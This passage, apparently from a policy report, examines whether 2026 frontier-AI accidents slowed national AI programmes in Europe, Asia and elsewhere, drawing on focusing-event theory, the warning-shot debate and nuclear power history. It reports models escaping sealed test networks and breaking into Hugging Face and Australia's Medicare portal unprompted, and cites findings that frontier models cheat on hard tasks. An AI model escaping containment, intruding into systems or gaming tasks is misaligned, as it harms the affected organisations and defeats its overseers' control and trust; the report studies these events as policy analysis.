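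In her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen sounded more cautious. She argued that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. She wanted to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when she had presented European AI as essential to Europe's independence. But her plans still included more computing capacity.

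By 30 November, von der Leyen had stopped playing down the need for a European frontier model. In a speech that day, she said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and "we need to speed up here". She added that its progress would be "at the mercy of others" if it had to rely on foreign AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Her main concern was still getting AI into use, as it had been in her earlier speech. China had proposed its export controls on AI between the two speeches, which may have contributed to the change.

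She gave her reason most plainly in Paris on 2 December, at a summit hosted by President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. "Over the past year, we have seen the United States and China restrict access," she said, meaning access to advanced technologies, and concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) also quotes Macron, who saw "no other choice" for Europeans than to accelerate and was convinced that they could win the race. No leader mentions the accidents in that report or in the French account by Boursorama (2026).

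At the summit, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. The plan, announced in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), is to combine public computing power with private investment in a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the aim as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers.

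The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. According to Libnanews, private partners have promised €800 million of support over five years, an average of €160 million a year, in money, computing time and engineering help. The launch documents do not break the sum down, so outsiders cannot tell how much cash the laboratory will receive. The founding partners include Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chip designer.

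The seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, or 2 per cent of the number in the American data centre Colossus 2. If the chips were comparable, it would be enough to train South Korea's A.X K1 forty or fifty times a year. This would be a lot of computing for a research laboratory but little for a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI.

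The founders do not seem to be trying to catch up in that way. They want the laboratory to work on models of the physical world, which predict what happens after an action, and on new training methods, simulation and tools for science. This research needs more computing power than a university has, and it is too far from a product for most investors. If some of it leads to a better kind of model, Europe would gain without copying the current American ones, but otherwise it will still depend on them.

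The states are setting up a European consortium to hold their shared computing capacity. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out the chip time. Other countries may join. The founders plan to start work in the second quarter of 2027 but have not yet chosen a director or decided who may reuse the laboratory's results. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wanted the next AI breakthroughs to be made in Europe as well as used there, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

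Two days after the summit, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting in December. Spielkamp had called for similar action in September. Since August the Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

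The Commission may achieve little. Some lawyers think that a research exemption in the EU's AI law covers the kind of testing in which the accidents happened. If they are right, the same exemption would presumably protect the new European laboratory. The harshest penalty, keeping American models off the market, would also deprive Europeans of the technology whose loss alarmed them in June, so fines or promises of better containment seem more likely.

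### Who signed and who is building

Comparing the signatories of the September call with the governments that fund AI projects gives a rough idea of whether those concerned about accidents also tend to be enthusiastic about building AI.

| Government | Signed the call at its launch | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, Netherlands | Yes | Founders of EFAI |
| France, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland | No | Founders of EFAI |
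| European Commission | Yes | Gigafactories, support for EFAI |
| Singapore | Yes | SEA-LION language models |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Falcon models, very large data centres |
| Canada | Yes | National computing capacity |
| United Kingdom | No | Sovereign AI fund, computing time for British models |
| India | No | IndiaAI Mission, new models in November |
| South Korea | No | New frontier project from 2027 |

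Some governments that are building their own frontier AI have signed the call, and others have not. Of the two largest disclosed spenders, the Emirates signed but Japan did not. Jetten signed in September and co-hosted the Paris summit ten weeks later. Stubb, who helped to start the call, also attended. The call remains open, so governments that have not signed have not necessarily rejected it.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks of AI cross borders and need international cooperation. He also wanted to use AI for Singapore's benefit. Few leaders would disagree with either point, and neither rules out a national programme.

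In Britain, the pressure since July has been to build more AI. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, urged it to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty, warning that without urgent action Britain could end up as a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

South Korea and India kept spending. The Korean National Assembly passed its budget for 2027, including the new frontier project, on the day of the Paris summit. India's government added the Chariot-1 models in late November, although it had planned and paid for most of its programme long before. The November launch therefore shows that India did not stop, but it is little evidence of how officials viewed the accidents.

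### China's warnings and laws

China's leaders have spoken about losing control of AI in stronger terms than most Western governments have. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a LessWrong post, called it the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative outlet.

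On 3 November China's state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such laws could make Chinese models safer. They would also give the government more control over the country's technology companies, which it might want regardless of any accident.

Neither the essay nor the planned laws amount to a slowdown. The essay could prepare officials for a change of policy, but it does not commit them to one. In September, China offered the United States more talks on AI safety, but its draft export controls in October treated AI as a national asset to protect.

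### Anthropic's delay

The only clear postponement came from a company, Anthropic. On 30 November, the day von der Leyen told Europe to speed up, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give it time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

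The delay may not matter much. In December, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller research at Anthropic continues, as does its competitors' work.

No state programme appears to have slowed in response. Within two days, EFAI had launched and South Korea had its budget. Governments that are well behind have little reason to copy a six-week delay at the frontier, because their own models are too weak to cause the accidents that worry Amodei and six weeks is too short for them to catch up. A longer stop by all the leading companies would better test whether these governments would slow down too, because it would give them a real chance to catch up.

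### Separating the accidents from the cut-off

The evidence that governments kept building consists mostly of announcements, which are biased towards that conclusion because governments publicise new laboratories but rarely announce that they have dropped a planned data centre. The CNAS index can't settle the matter yet because its data stop in June, so a modest slowdown could go unnoticed until a new edition covers the rest of the year.

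Budgets also respond slowly. The gigafactories date from early 2025, and a government that lost confidence in AI in August might not show it before its 2027 or 2028 budget. Five months without a cancelled programme is therefore limited evidence that governments have kept their confidence.

The hardest problem in judging the accidents' effect is that the June cut-off came less than six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A government may have heard in June that it needed its own AI and in July that AI was dangerous. If it then kept its programme, the accidents may have had no effect, or the cut-off may have outweighed their restraining effect. We can't tell which from the decision alone.

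By 17 June, before the accidents began in July, Reuters had quoted the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, as saying that France "must have its own tools". Macron and von der Leyen made much the same argument in December, after five months of accidents. The accidents therefore did not create Europe's case for independence or persuade its leaders to drop it. What the leaders would have done without the cut-off is still unknown.

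Almost no country heard about the accidents without also having reason to fear a cut-off, because the June order covered foreigners everywhere, so a good comparison is hard to find. The United States comes closest, but the companies that had the accidents are based there, and it has its own reasons to keep ahead of China. The next useful evidence will probably be the gigafactory awards, due in early 2027, and the money that the seven founders of EFAI actually commit.

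## How an accident abroad enters a government's decision

Governments' actions in 2026 don't by themselves show how much weight they gave to the accidents, so it helps to follow the news of an accident from the first report to the decision. For an accident abroad to stop a national programme, officials have to notice it, somebody has to assign the blame, and ministers have to judge whether it could happen at home and compare their options. Then someone with the power to stop the programme has to want to. The news can stop influencing the decision at any of these steps, so a government can go on building without ever deciding that the danger is acceptable.

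### Getting noticed

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Kingdon thought that policy changes when officials take a problem seriously, a proposal is ready and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. Officials seldom take a problem seriously because of statistics alone, and a disaster can prompt them to do so.

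Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, gave the idea a testable definition. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or points to worse harm later, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much effect, and many disasters have none.

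The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits most of this definition. It was sudden, it was the first publicly known case, and it suggested that worse incidents could follow. But the harm fell on one American company, so a minister in Seoul or Delhi had less reason to treat it as their own problem.

More harmful incidents do not always get more attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a Substack essay, contrasts the slight reaction to this attack with the letters OpenAI received on 3 August from leaders of a congressional subcommittee and from fifteen Republican state attorneys general. The essay attributes the difference to how the events were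 reported. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's accidents themselves and stressed that they mattered, while lesser-known security firms reported the Mexican case. Another possible explanation is that a person directed the Mexican attack, whereas OpenAI's models acted without instructions and found a previously unknown software flaw.

If CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) is right, foreign governments hear mainly about the accidents that American companies choose to publicise. In the essay, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan add that companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident that harms an outsider than one that stays inside their own systems.

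DeLeo and colleagues also report that a single event rarely changes policy, and that experience has to accumulate. If so, the series of disclosures from July to October should have mattered more than the first one. But repetition can also dull the effect. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, lists suddenness and surprise among the things that make an accident persuasive, because people get used to a danger that grows gradually.

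### Blame and distance

A minister loses nothing by blaming a foreign company for an accident abroad, whereas an accident at home embarrasses someone in the government, who may try to present it as bad luck.

Ministers had several explanations to choose from in 2026 and could draw a different lesson from each. If the cause was a contractor who had left the internet connected or a poor sandbox built by OpenAI, the remedy was a more careful contractor or a better sandbox. Scanlon and Egan blame a more general problem: no developer knows how to make a capable model reliably pursue what its makers intend. They cite METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, which found that at least one in six successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. Under this explanation, any country that built an equally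 capable model would have the same trouble.

Officials then judge how close the accident was to them. *The Logic of Policy Change after Crisis* (Nohrstedt and Weible, 2010) distinguishes a crisis's geographic closeness from its closeness to the policies a government is responsible for. Australia was geographically close, because the agent broke into its Medicare portal, but it had no frontier programme to stop. South Korea was close in policy, because it was planning a frontier model, but the break-ins happened elsewhere. Hardly any government outside the United States was close in both ways.

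### Choosing a response

Researchers who study what officials learn from disasters separate learning about policy tools from learning about the problem. After an AI accident, the first kind might lead officials to require better-sealed tests or faster reports, and the second might lead them to ask whether anyone should be building such systems. The first is much easier for a ministry that already has a programme. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove officials have learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing institutions.

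Politicians also tend to adopt proposals that already exist. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved the federal emergency agency, FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks gave no reason for the move, because the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had worked reasonably well. The change shifted attention towards terrorism and weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. An official who has wanted a national AI model for years can use an accident in the same way, as Australia used Medicare to support a law it was already preparing.

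Stopping a programme takes stronger pressure, which usually comes from voters. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) compared twelve democracies in the two years after the 2011 accident. They suggest that policy is more likely to change when protesters agree with general public opinion and have major political allies. Germany's government turned against nuclear power after the accident. Using surveys and simulations, Meyer and Schoen (2017) estimated in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* that this seems to have kept the governing parties from losing votes but did not win them new ones. Leaders therefore have most reason to stop a programme when continuing it would lose them votes.

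Little of this pressure fell on national AI programmes in 2026. Australians were worried about AI, but a voter who fears an American company's agent has no obvious reason to vote against a government for funding a translation model.

### Four reasons to carry on

Even a government that follows accidents abroad closely and takes them seriously may find reasons to keep building. One is that if a careless foreign company was at fault, the accident is weak evidence about a careful domestic one. Many governments later reasoned this way about Chernobyl, which they blamed on Soviet design. The argument fits the accidents at Anthropic and Meta better than the break-in at Hugging Face.

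An accident also shows governments what the technology can do. Models that can escape a sealed network and break into a company without help are alarming, and a defence ministry may want them for that reason. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the admission, Sam Altman was in Washington to press for a quick release of the model involved. Cory Ondrejka's *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026) argues from the same break-in that people who defend computer systems need access to the most capable models.

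Ondrejka's case rests on the investigation, which also shows the danger of depending on the company whose model failed. When Hugging Face's security staff tried to study the attack with commercial AI services, the services' safety controls got in the way, so the staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese one had helped to defend it. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, partly out of frustration at this, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia also gains when more people run their own models, because they need chips. The episode gives a government a good argument for keeping an open-weight model ready, but a weaker argument for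 training its own.

Many governments were already inclined to see dependence as the main danger. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) summarises research and a workshop held on 17 June, days after the American order against Anthropic. It found that debates about sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies rarely covered risks such as rogue AI agents, which seemed remote compared with economic worries. It also found that the order had strengthened the focus on dependence. The memo acknowledged that this focus could change once widely available models caused serious harm across borders. Judging by the European leaders' speeches in December, it had not yet changed.

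A country is exposed to foreign AI whether or not it builds its own. A Mexican model would not have prevented the attack on Mexico's agencies, and a frontier model entered Australia's Medicare portal even though Australia had not built one. Cancelling a national programme would remove only the risk that the programme adds. A government can therefore consider frontier AI very dangerous and still consistently fund a small national model. The argument is much weaker for the United States, because American companies create a large share of the total risk.

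### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how these reasons can change a decision. The figures are invented and purely illustrative, in billions of euros a year. Suppose a government values its programme like this:

Net value = (chance of cut-off × loss) + other benefits − cost − (added accident risk × damage)

The loss is what the country would suffer if a foreign supplier cut it off and it had no AI of its own. The other benefits include skills, language services and business for local companies. The damage is the harm from a serious accident caused by the country's own programme.

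At first, the government faces a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off that would cause a loss of 40. Its own programme would cost 5, bring other benefits of 3, and add a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would do damage of 100.

| How the government reads the news | Chance of cut-off | Added accident risk | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any accident | 10% | 1% | 4 + 3 − 5 − 1 | +1 |
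| The accident could happen here | 10% | 3% | 4 + 3 − 5 − 3 | −1 |
| The foreign company was mostly to blame | 10% | 1.5% | 4 + 3 − 5 − 1.5 | +0.5 |
| It could happen here, and a cut-off is likelier too | 15% | 3% | 6 + 3 − 5 − 3 | +1 |

If the government concludes that its own programme is much riskier than it had thought, the programme's value falls below zero and the government stops it. If it blames the foreign company, its estimate of its own risk rises only a little and it continues. In the last row, it accepts that its programme is three times as risky as it had thought, but it has also become more afraid of losing access, and the two changes cancel exactly. With these figures, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of a cut-off offsets one extra percentage point of accident risk.

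An accident abroad can plausibly increase the fear of a cut-off. Washington justified its June order on safety grounds, so foreign customers may expect it to restrict a model again after a worse failure.

An impressive accident can have the same effect by raising the government's estimate of the harm from losing access. If that estimate rises from 40 to 60, the first term becomes 6 and the programme is again worth +1, even with a 3 per cent accident risk. Exposure to foreign systems does not appear in the sum because it does not change the programme's value. If the expected damage from foreign AI doubled from 5 to 10, the country would suffer the extra 5 with or without its own programme.

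The sum assumes that a national programme prevents the whole loss from a cut-off, which is doubtful for a country that still needs foreign chips and the best foreign models. If the programme prevented only half the loss, it would be worth −1 before any accident happened. The sum also compares building only with doing nothing. A stored open-weight model that cost 0.1 a year and prevented half the loss would be worth +1.9, more than the programme in any row of the table. The government could also spend more on safety, and if an extra 0.5 a year brought the accident risk back from 3 to 1 per cent, the programme would be worth +0.5 and the government would not need to cancel it.

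The decision depends on whether a probability is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, but nobody can measure the probabilities that precisely. Multiplying a small chance by large damage also treats a rare disaster like a small yearly loss, which a cautious government might refuse to do. The calculation leaves out harm to other countries. It also omits the minister's career and the companies that depend on the contracts, which can keep a programme going when its net value is negative.

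### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about an AI catastrophe have argued for years about "warning shots", accidents serious enough to reveal the danger but small enough for humanity to recover from. Some expect a warning shot to be a "Chernobyl moment" for AI that brings restraint, while others expect governments and companies to explain it away.

Disasters have led to restraint before. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Aviation security changed worldwide after 11 September, showing that a disaster in one country can alter rules in many others. Scanlon and Egan hope for something similar in AI. In a piece published six days after OpenAI's admission, they called the break-in a warning shot and urged Washington to act while such events were still only warnings. They wanted more research on controlling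 models, oversight of models that companies use internally, compulsory incident reports and more money for CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI.

None of those proposals would stop anyone from building. Their piece calls for action, which is evidence that informed people took the accident seriously but not that action followed. The incident-reporting bill they mention reached Congress on 25 June, before anyone had announced the break-in.

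The sceptics' main evidence is Covid-19. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued that the pandemic was a warning shot about biological dangers and that governments still did far less than they should to prevent a worse pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts that even a large shock might bring a minimal, unserious or disastrously counterproductive response. The essayist Gwern sees a problem in the idea of a warning shot itself, because people only observe an event in which the worst did not happen, and some will take it as a warning while others see a bug that has now been fixed.

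Research on natural disasters gives the sceptics some support. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters improved their disaster policies no more than others, and if anything slightly less. The governments scored their own progress, so the measure is weak. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a government can stop developing AI but cannot stop natural hazards. But these disasters happened at home, and governments should find an accident in another country even easier to ignore.

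Neither camp can rely heavily on the wider literature. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) screened nearly 1,400 articles from two decades for *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* and found that scholars often assume crises cause policy change without explaining how.

A more theoretical objection comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race in which the runner-up gets almost nothing. Each state compares leading the race with following. A disaster would hurt it in both cases, so the harm cancels out and a frightening accident barely affects the race. An accident may even speed up the race if a state thinks disaster is more likely should its rival win. For example, a state might put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent if it wins and 3 per cent if its rival does. If it thinks a disaster would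 do 100 units of harm, winning reduces the expected harm by 2 units. If an accident persuades it that a disaster would do 200 units of harm, winning reduces the expected harm by 4, so it has more reason to hurry.

In that model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. The model is a reasonable picture of how the US and Chinese governments might think, but it fits middle powers badly because they are not about to win the race.

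Not everyone accepts the lesson from Covid-19. In the discussion under Soares's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that one failure is limited evidence, since governments are sometimes bad at an easy task and good at a harder one. Others cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases as counterexamples. Kaj Sotala recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. By that reasoning, AI would be hard to restrain, because governments and companies want it very much. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, had expected an accident to have its effect more through AI companies than through governments.

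So far 2026 has fitted that last expectation best. Anthropic quickly halted its hacking tests, while governments mostly drafted rules and went on with their own programmes. But the accidents did little damage, and a serious one might bring a different reaction. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, prefers warnings to come early, when systems are easier to control and people have time to respond, but doubts that attention alone will solve a hard technical problem. He also expects fewer warnings as systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer, and if so, a few years without accidents would not be reassuring.

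The two camps also disagree on whether successful restraint means new duties for developers or states no longer building. The accidents of 2026 have already brought some new duties closer, but there is almost no sign of states stopping. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question which warnings would move which decision-makers, and that question remains open for national AI programmes.

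### Are home-built systems safer?

A government could go further than excusing its programme and claim that AI built at home is safer. It has some grounds for this, since it can inspect a domestic laboratory, attach conditions to public computing time and demand prompt reports. A domestic company under a strict reporting law would have less room to delay, as OpenAI did in reporting the Medicare break-in.

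Relying on the American government to supervise American companies is a poor substitute for a national programme. According to Scanlon and Egan, Washington does not oversee the models that companies use internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The American agency CAISI has about $10 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has about $88 million and priority access to large public computers.

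Countries that set up their own AI oversight could borrow from nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that does this and finds researchers fairly optimistic about domestic rules. They suggest deciding in advance which events a developer must report, and adapting the laws that make nuclear operators pay for accidents. They also note that the inner workings of AI models are hard to understand and that private companies control much of the technology.

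A state that has put money and reputation into a laboratory, or owns part of it, may be slow to shut it down after an accident.

The other difficulty is the number of developers. Suppose, again for illustration, that each developer of dangerous systems has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 6 per cent with three developers and about 18 per cent with ten. Even if good oversight halved the risk at all ten, the chance would be nearly 10 per cent, still higher than with three. In practice the accidents are not independent. One contractor's error led to break-ins by both Anthropic's and Meta's models, so developers who share suppliers may have accidents from the same cause.

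This calculation currently overstates the danger from national programmes, because most of their models are too weak to escape. But older capabilities get cheaper quickly, so within a few years many more states will be able to afford models as capable as those that escaped in July. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the spread of hardware and better algorithms will make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, and that nobody may recognise the point of no return when it arrives.

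Oversight at home makes a country safer only to the extent that people there use the home-built system instead of a foreign one. A national programme that adds a developer without replacing one therefore raises the total risk, though by very little while its models are weak. The programme could offset some of that risk if the people who learned to train the national model then tested foreign ones, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does.

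## Nuclear power: countries that continued and countries that stopped

The AI accidents of 2026 are too recent to show how long an accident abroad affects governments, but nuclear power offers nearly half a century of evidence. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were reported worldwide, and after each one the governments that were building reactors had to decide whether to continue.

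### The three accidents

Nuclear fuel stays very hot after a reactor shuts down, and it melts unless water keeps flowing over it. On 28 March 1979 a pump failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and a valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Confusing instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the fuel melted. The concrete building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear harm to the health of people living nearby. Reporters arrived the same day, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

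Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 its fourth reactor ran out of control during a safety test and exploded, according to Chouha's *Accident de Tchernobyl* (2016). The design let the nuclear reaction speed up as the cooling water boiled, and the reactor had no strong building around it. Two workers died that night, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, and estimates of total eventual cancer deaths start at about 4,000. More than 500,000 people worked on the clean-up, according to IRSN, a French nuclear safety institute.

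The Soviet government kept quiet about Chernobyl until staff at Forsmark, a Swedish power station, noticed raised radiation levels and Swedish experts traced the fallout to its source. These findings forced Moscow to inform the world, according to Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (2020), a collection of national histories.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and television cameras filmed hydrogen explosions tearing open the buildings. Six workers died during the emergency, from causes that included heart disease, and about 175 received significant doses of radiation, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania. The earthquake and tsunami killed more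 than 18,500 people. Local authorities also attribute more than 2,000 later deaths to the strain of the evacuation.

After Three Mile Island, governments elsewhere could point out that the containment building had held, and after Chernobyl they could blame Soviet design and secrecy. Fukushima was harder to dismiss, because Japan was rich and technically advanced and the plant's oldest reactors were of American design.

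Some of the safety changes were international. After Chernobyl, electricity companies around the world formed an association to inspect one another's plants, as American companies had done in 1979. In 1986 governments signed a treaty that requires them to give prompt notice of an accident whose radiation could cross a border. After Fukushima, regulators in the European Union checked how well every plant would withstand earthquakes, floods and a long loss of power.

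### Why France chose reactors

In the 1950s most European politicians expected nuclear power to bring cheap electricity, new industries and less dependence on imported coal and oil. Electricity companies were often more cautious, and Kirchhof describes how many joined only when the state paid for the research and took on the financial risk. Some governments also wanted to be able to make a bomb. Sweden first planned reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and could produce plutonium for weapons, and it formally gave up the weapons aim in 1968.

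France went further with nuclear power than any other country. The historian Gabrielle Hecht traces this partly to the Second World War, which damaged French power and the French empire. In *The Radiance of France* (1998) she argues that nuclear technology offered the country a new source of greatness. The French title, *Le rayonnement de la France*, uses a word meaning both radiation and influence. Hecht told the Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2015) that the press compared the first reactors to the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe, and those at Chinon, in the Loire valley, to the local castles. The nuclear organisations' public relations departments encouraged these comparisons.

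Two of these organisations shaped the programme. General de Gaulle founded the atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945, and it answered directly to the prime minister. The state electricity company, EDF, built power stations. Both worked on a French design that used natural uranium, but the CEA wanted plutonium for bombs and EDF wanted cheap electricity. Hunt's review of *The Radiance of France* says Hecht calls their pursuit of political aims through engineering choices "technopolitics".

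EDF's priorities eventually won, and in 1969 France dropped its own reactor design for an American one, the pressurised-water reactor, which promised cheaper electricity. Fuel melted in a French reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux the same year, and the press connected the two events, although Hecht points out that EDF had made its decision before the accident. Prestige helps to explain why France started early and had many nuclear engineers, but it explains less well why the country then built so many reactors of American origin.

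Oil prices helped push France towards nuclear power. The price of oil quadrupled in less than four months in the winter of 1973–74, and France's bill for imported oil rose from 1.5 per cent of GDP to nearly 6 per cent, according to the Institut Molinari (2025), a French think tank. Imported oil met 70 per cent of the country's energy needs. Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal, and Britain knew that North Sea oil would soon arrive, according to *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* in Works in Progress.

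In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer said on television that France "has not been favoured by nature in energy resources" and that nuclear electricity was its great chance, according to Energy Monitor. The Messmer plan aimed to have 44 plants under construction by 1980. The Institut Molinari puts the first orders at 13 reactors, counting government decisions up to 1975, while Works in Progress puts them at 16, counting EDF's orders in 1974. The plan pushed French industry to its limit, but EDF and the CEA already had twenty years' experience building reactors, according to Mangeon and Roger's *A New Nuclear Plan for France?*.

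EDF's economists supplied the calculations that justified France's nuclear plan. In *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?*, Fraysse reconstructs these calculations from the archives and finds that they left out the risk of an accident and the cost of dealing with radioactive waste, and assumed that electricity use would double every ten years. Fraysse considers the choice essentially political, although the later rise in the price of oil made it look economically sensible.

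Critics doubt that the plan made France independent. Forty of the 44 plants were to use licences from the American company Westinghouse, and France has never produced much uranium, according to Energy Transition's *French nuclear power history* (2015). Hecht adds that much of the uranium came from Niger, Gabon and Madagascar, and that buying it there helped France keep its influence after the end of empire. The defenders' best reply is that uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity and easy to store. If deliveries stop, a government with several years' supply has time to find another seller, which it would not have with oil.

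### Why France went on building

Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the plan, and one protester died at Creys-Malville in 1977. Mangeon and Roger find that the opponents stopped a few plants, such as Plogoff in Brittany, but not the programme.

Hecht's interview explains why French opponents of nuclear power could do so little. The Communists opposed a French bomb but strongly supported nuclear electricity, and the Socialists supported it despite criticism from the CFDT, a trade union with members inside the industry. An official inquiry examined whether each plant served the public, but it had no real way to conclude that a plant did not. Opponents in the United States could use hearings and courts to delay a plant until its owner gave up, but in France the state owned the electricity company and all the large parties supported its nuclear programme.

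Three Mile Island was an awkward accident for France because the damaged reactor was a pressurised-water type, like the ones EDF was building. The government could not blame a different reactor design, but it could point out that the containment building had held. French engineers revised their emergency procedures and later fitted filters that would let gas out of a damaged reactor building while trapping most of the radioactive particles.

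Chernobyl was easier to explain away in France because its type of reactor existed only in Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania, as IRSN notes. This was a good reason to think that a French reactor would not fail in the same way, but it did not rule out other kinds of accident. Officials handled the news badly. Pierre Pellerin, who led the radiation protection service, announced on 30 April that the first fallout had reached France and posed no danger, but because of the May Day holiday only a few media outlets reported this, and not until 2 May. Many people came to believe he had claimed that the radioactive cloud stopped at the border, though he never did, according to a history by France's nuclear safety authority, ASN (2023). Distrust of the official account led to the creation of CRIIRAD, an independent group that measures radiation.

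Most of the reactors France built after Chernobyl were already under way when the accident happened. France began only two more between then and 2007, both at Civaux, probably mainly because it already had too many. In 1973 planners forecast that the country would use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used 303, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. Some countries cancelled planned reactors when demand fell short, but the French utility EDF did not cancel any orders.

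France's long pause in building reactors was expensive. A parliamentary inquiry found that the country's electricity surplus had given its leaders an "illusion" of overcapacity, according to Vie publique's *Souveraineté énergétique* (2023). By the time France built another reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, it had lost many of its welders and engineers, and the reactor joined the grid in 2024, twelve years late. After the Fukushima accident, the French utility EDF also had to add protected emergency generators and a team that could rush equipment to any plant in trouble.

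France considered a partial retreat. A 2015 law aimed to cut nuclear power's share of the country's electricity from about 75 per cent to 50 per cent, and EDF closed its oldest plant, Fessenheim, in 2020. President Macron announced new reactors in February 2022, and parliament dropped the 50 per cent target the following year. On 12 February 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu confirmed plans for six new reactors, with eight more under study, and compared himself to Messmer, according to the Institut Avant-garde (2026).

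### Starting or continuing after someone else's accident

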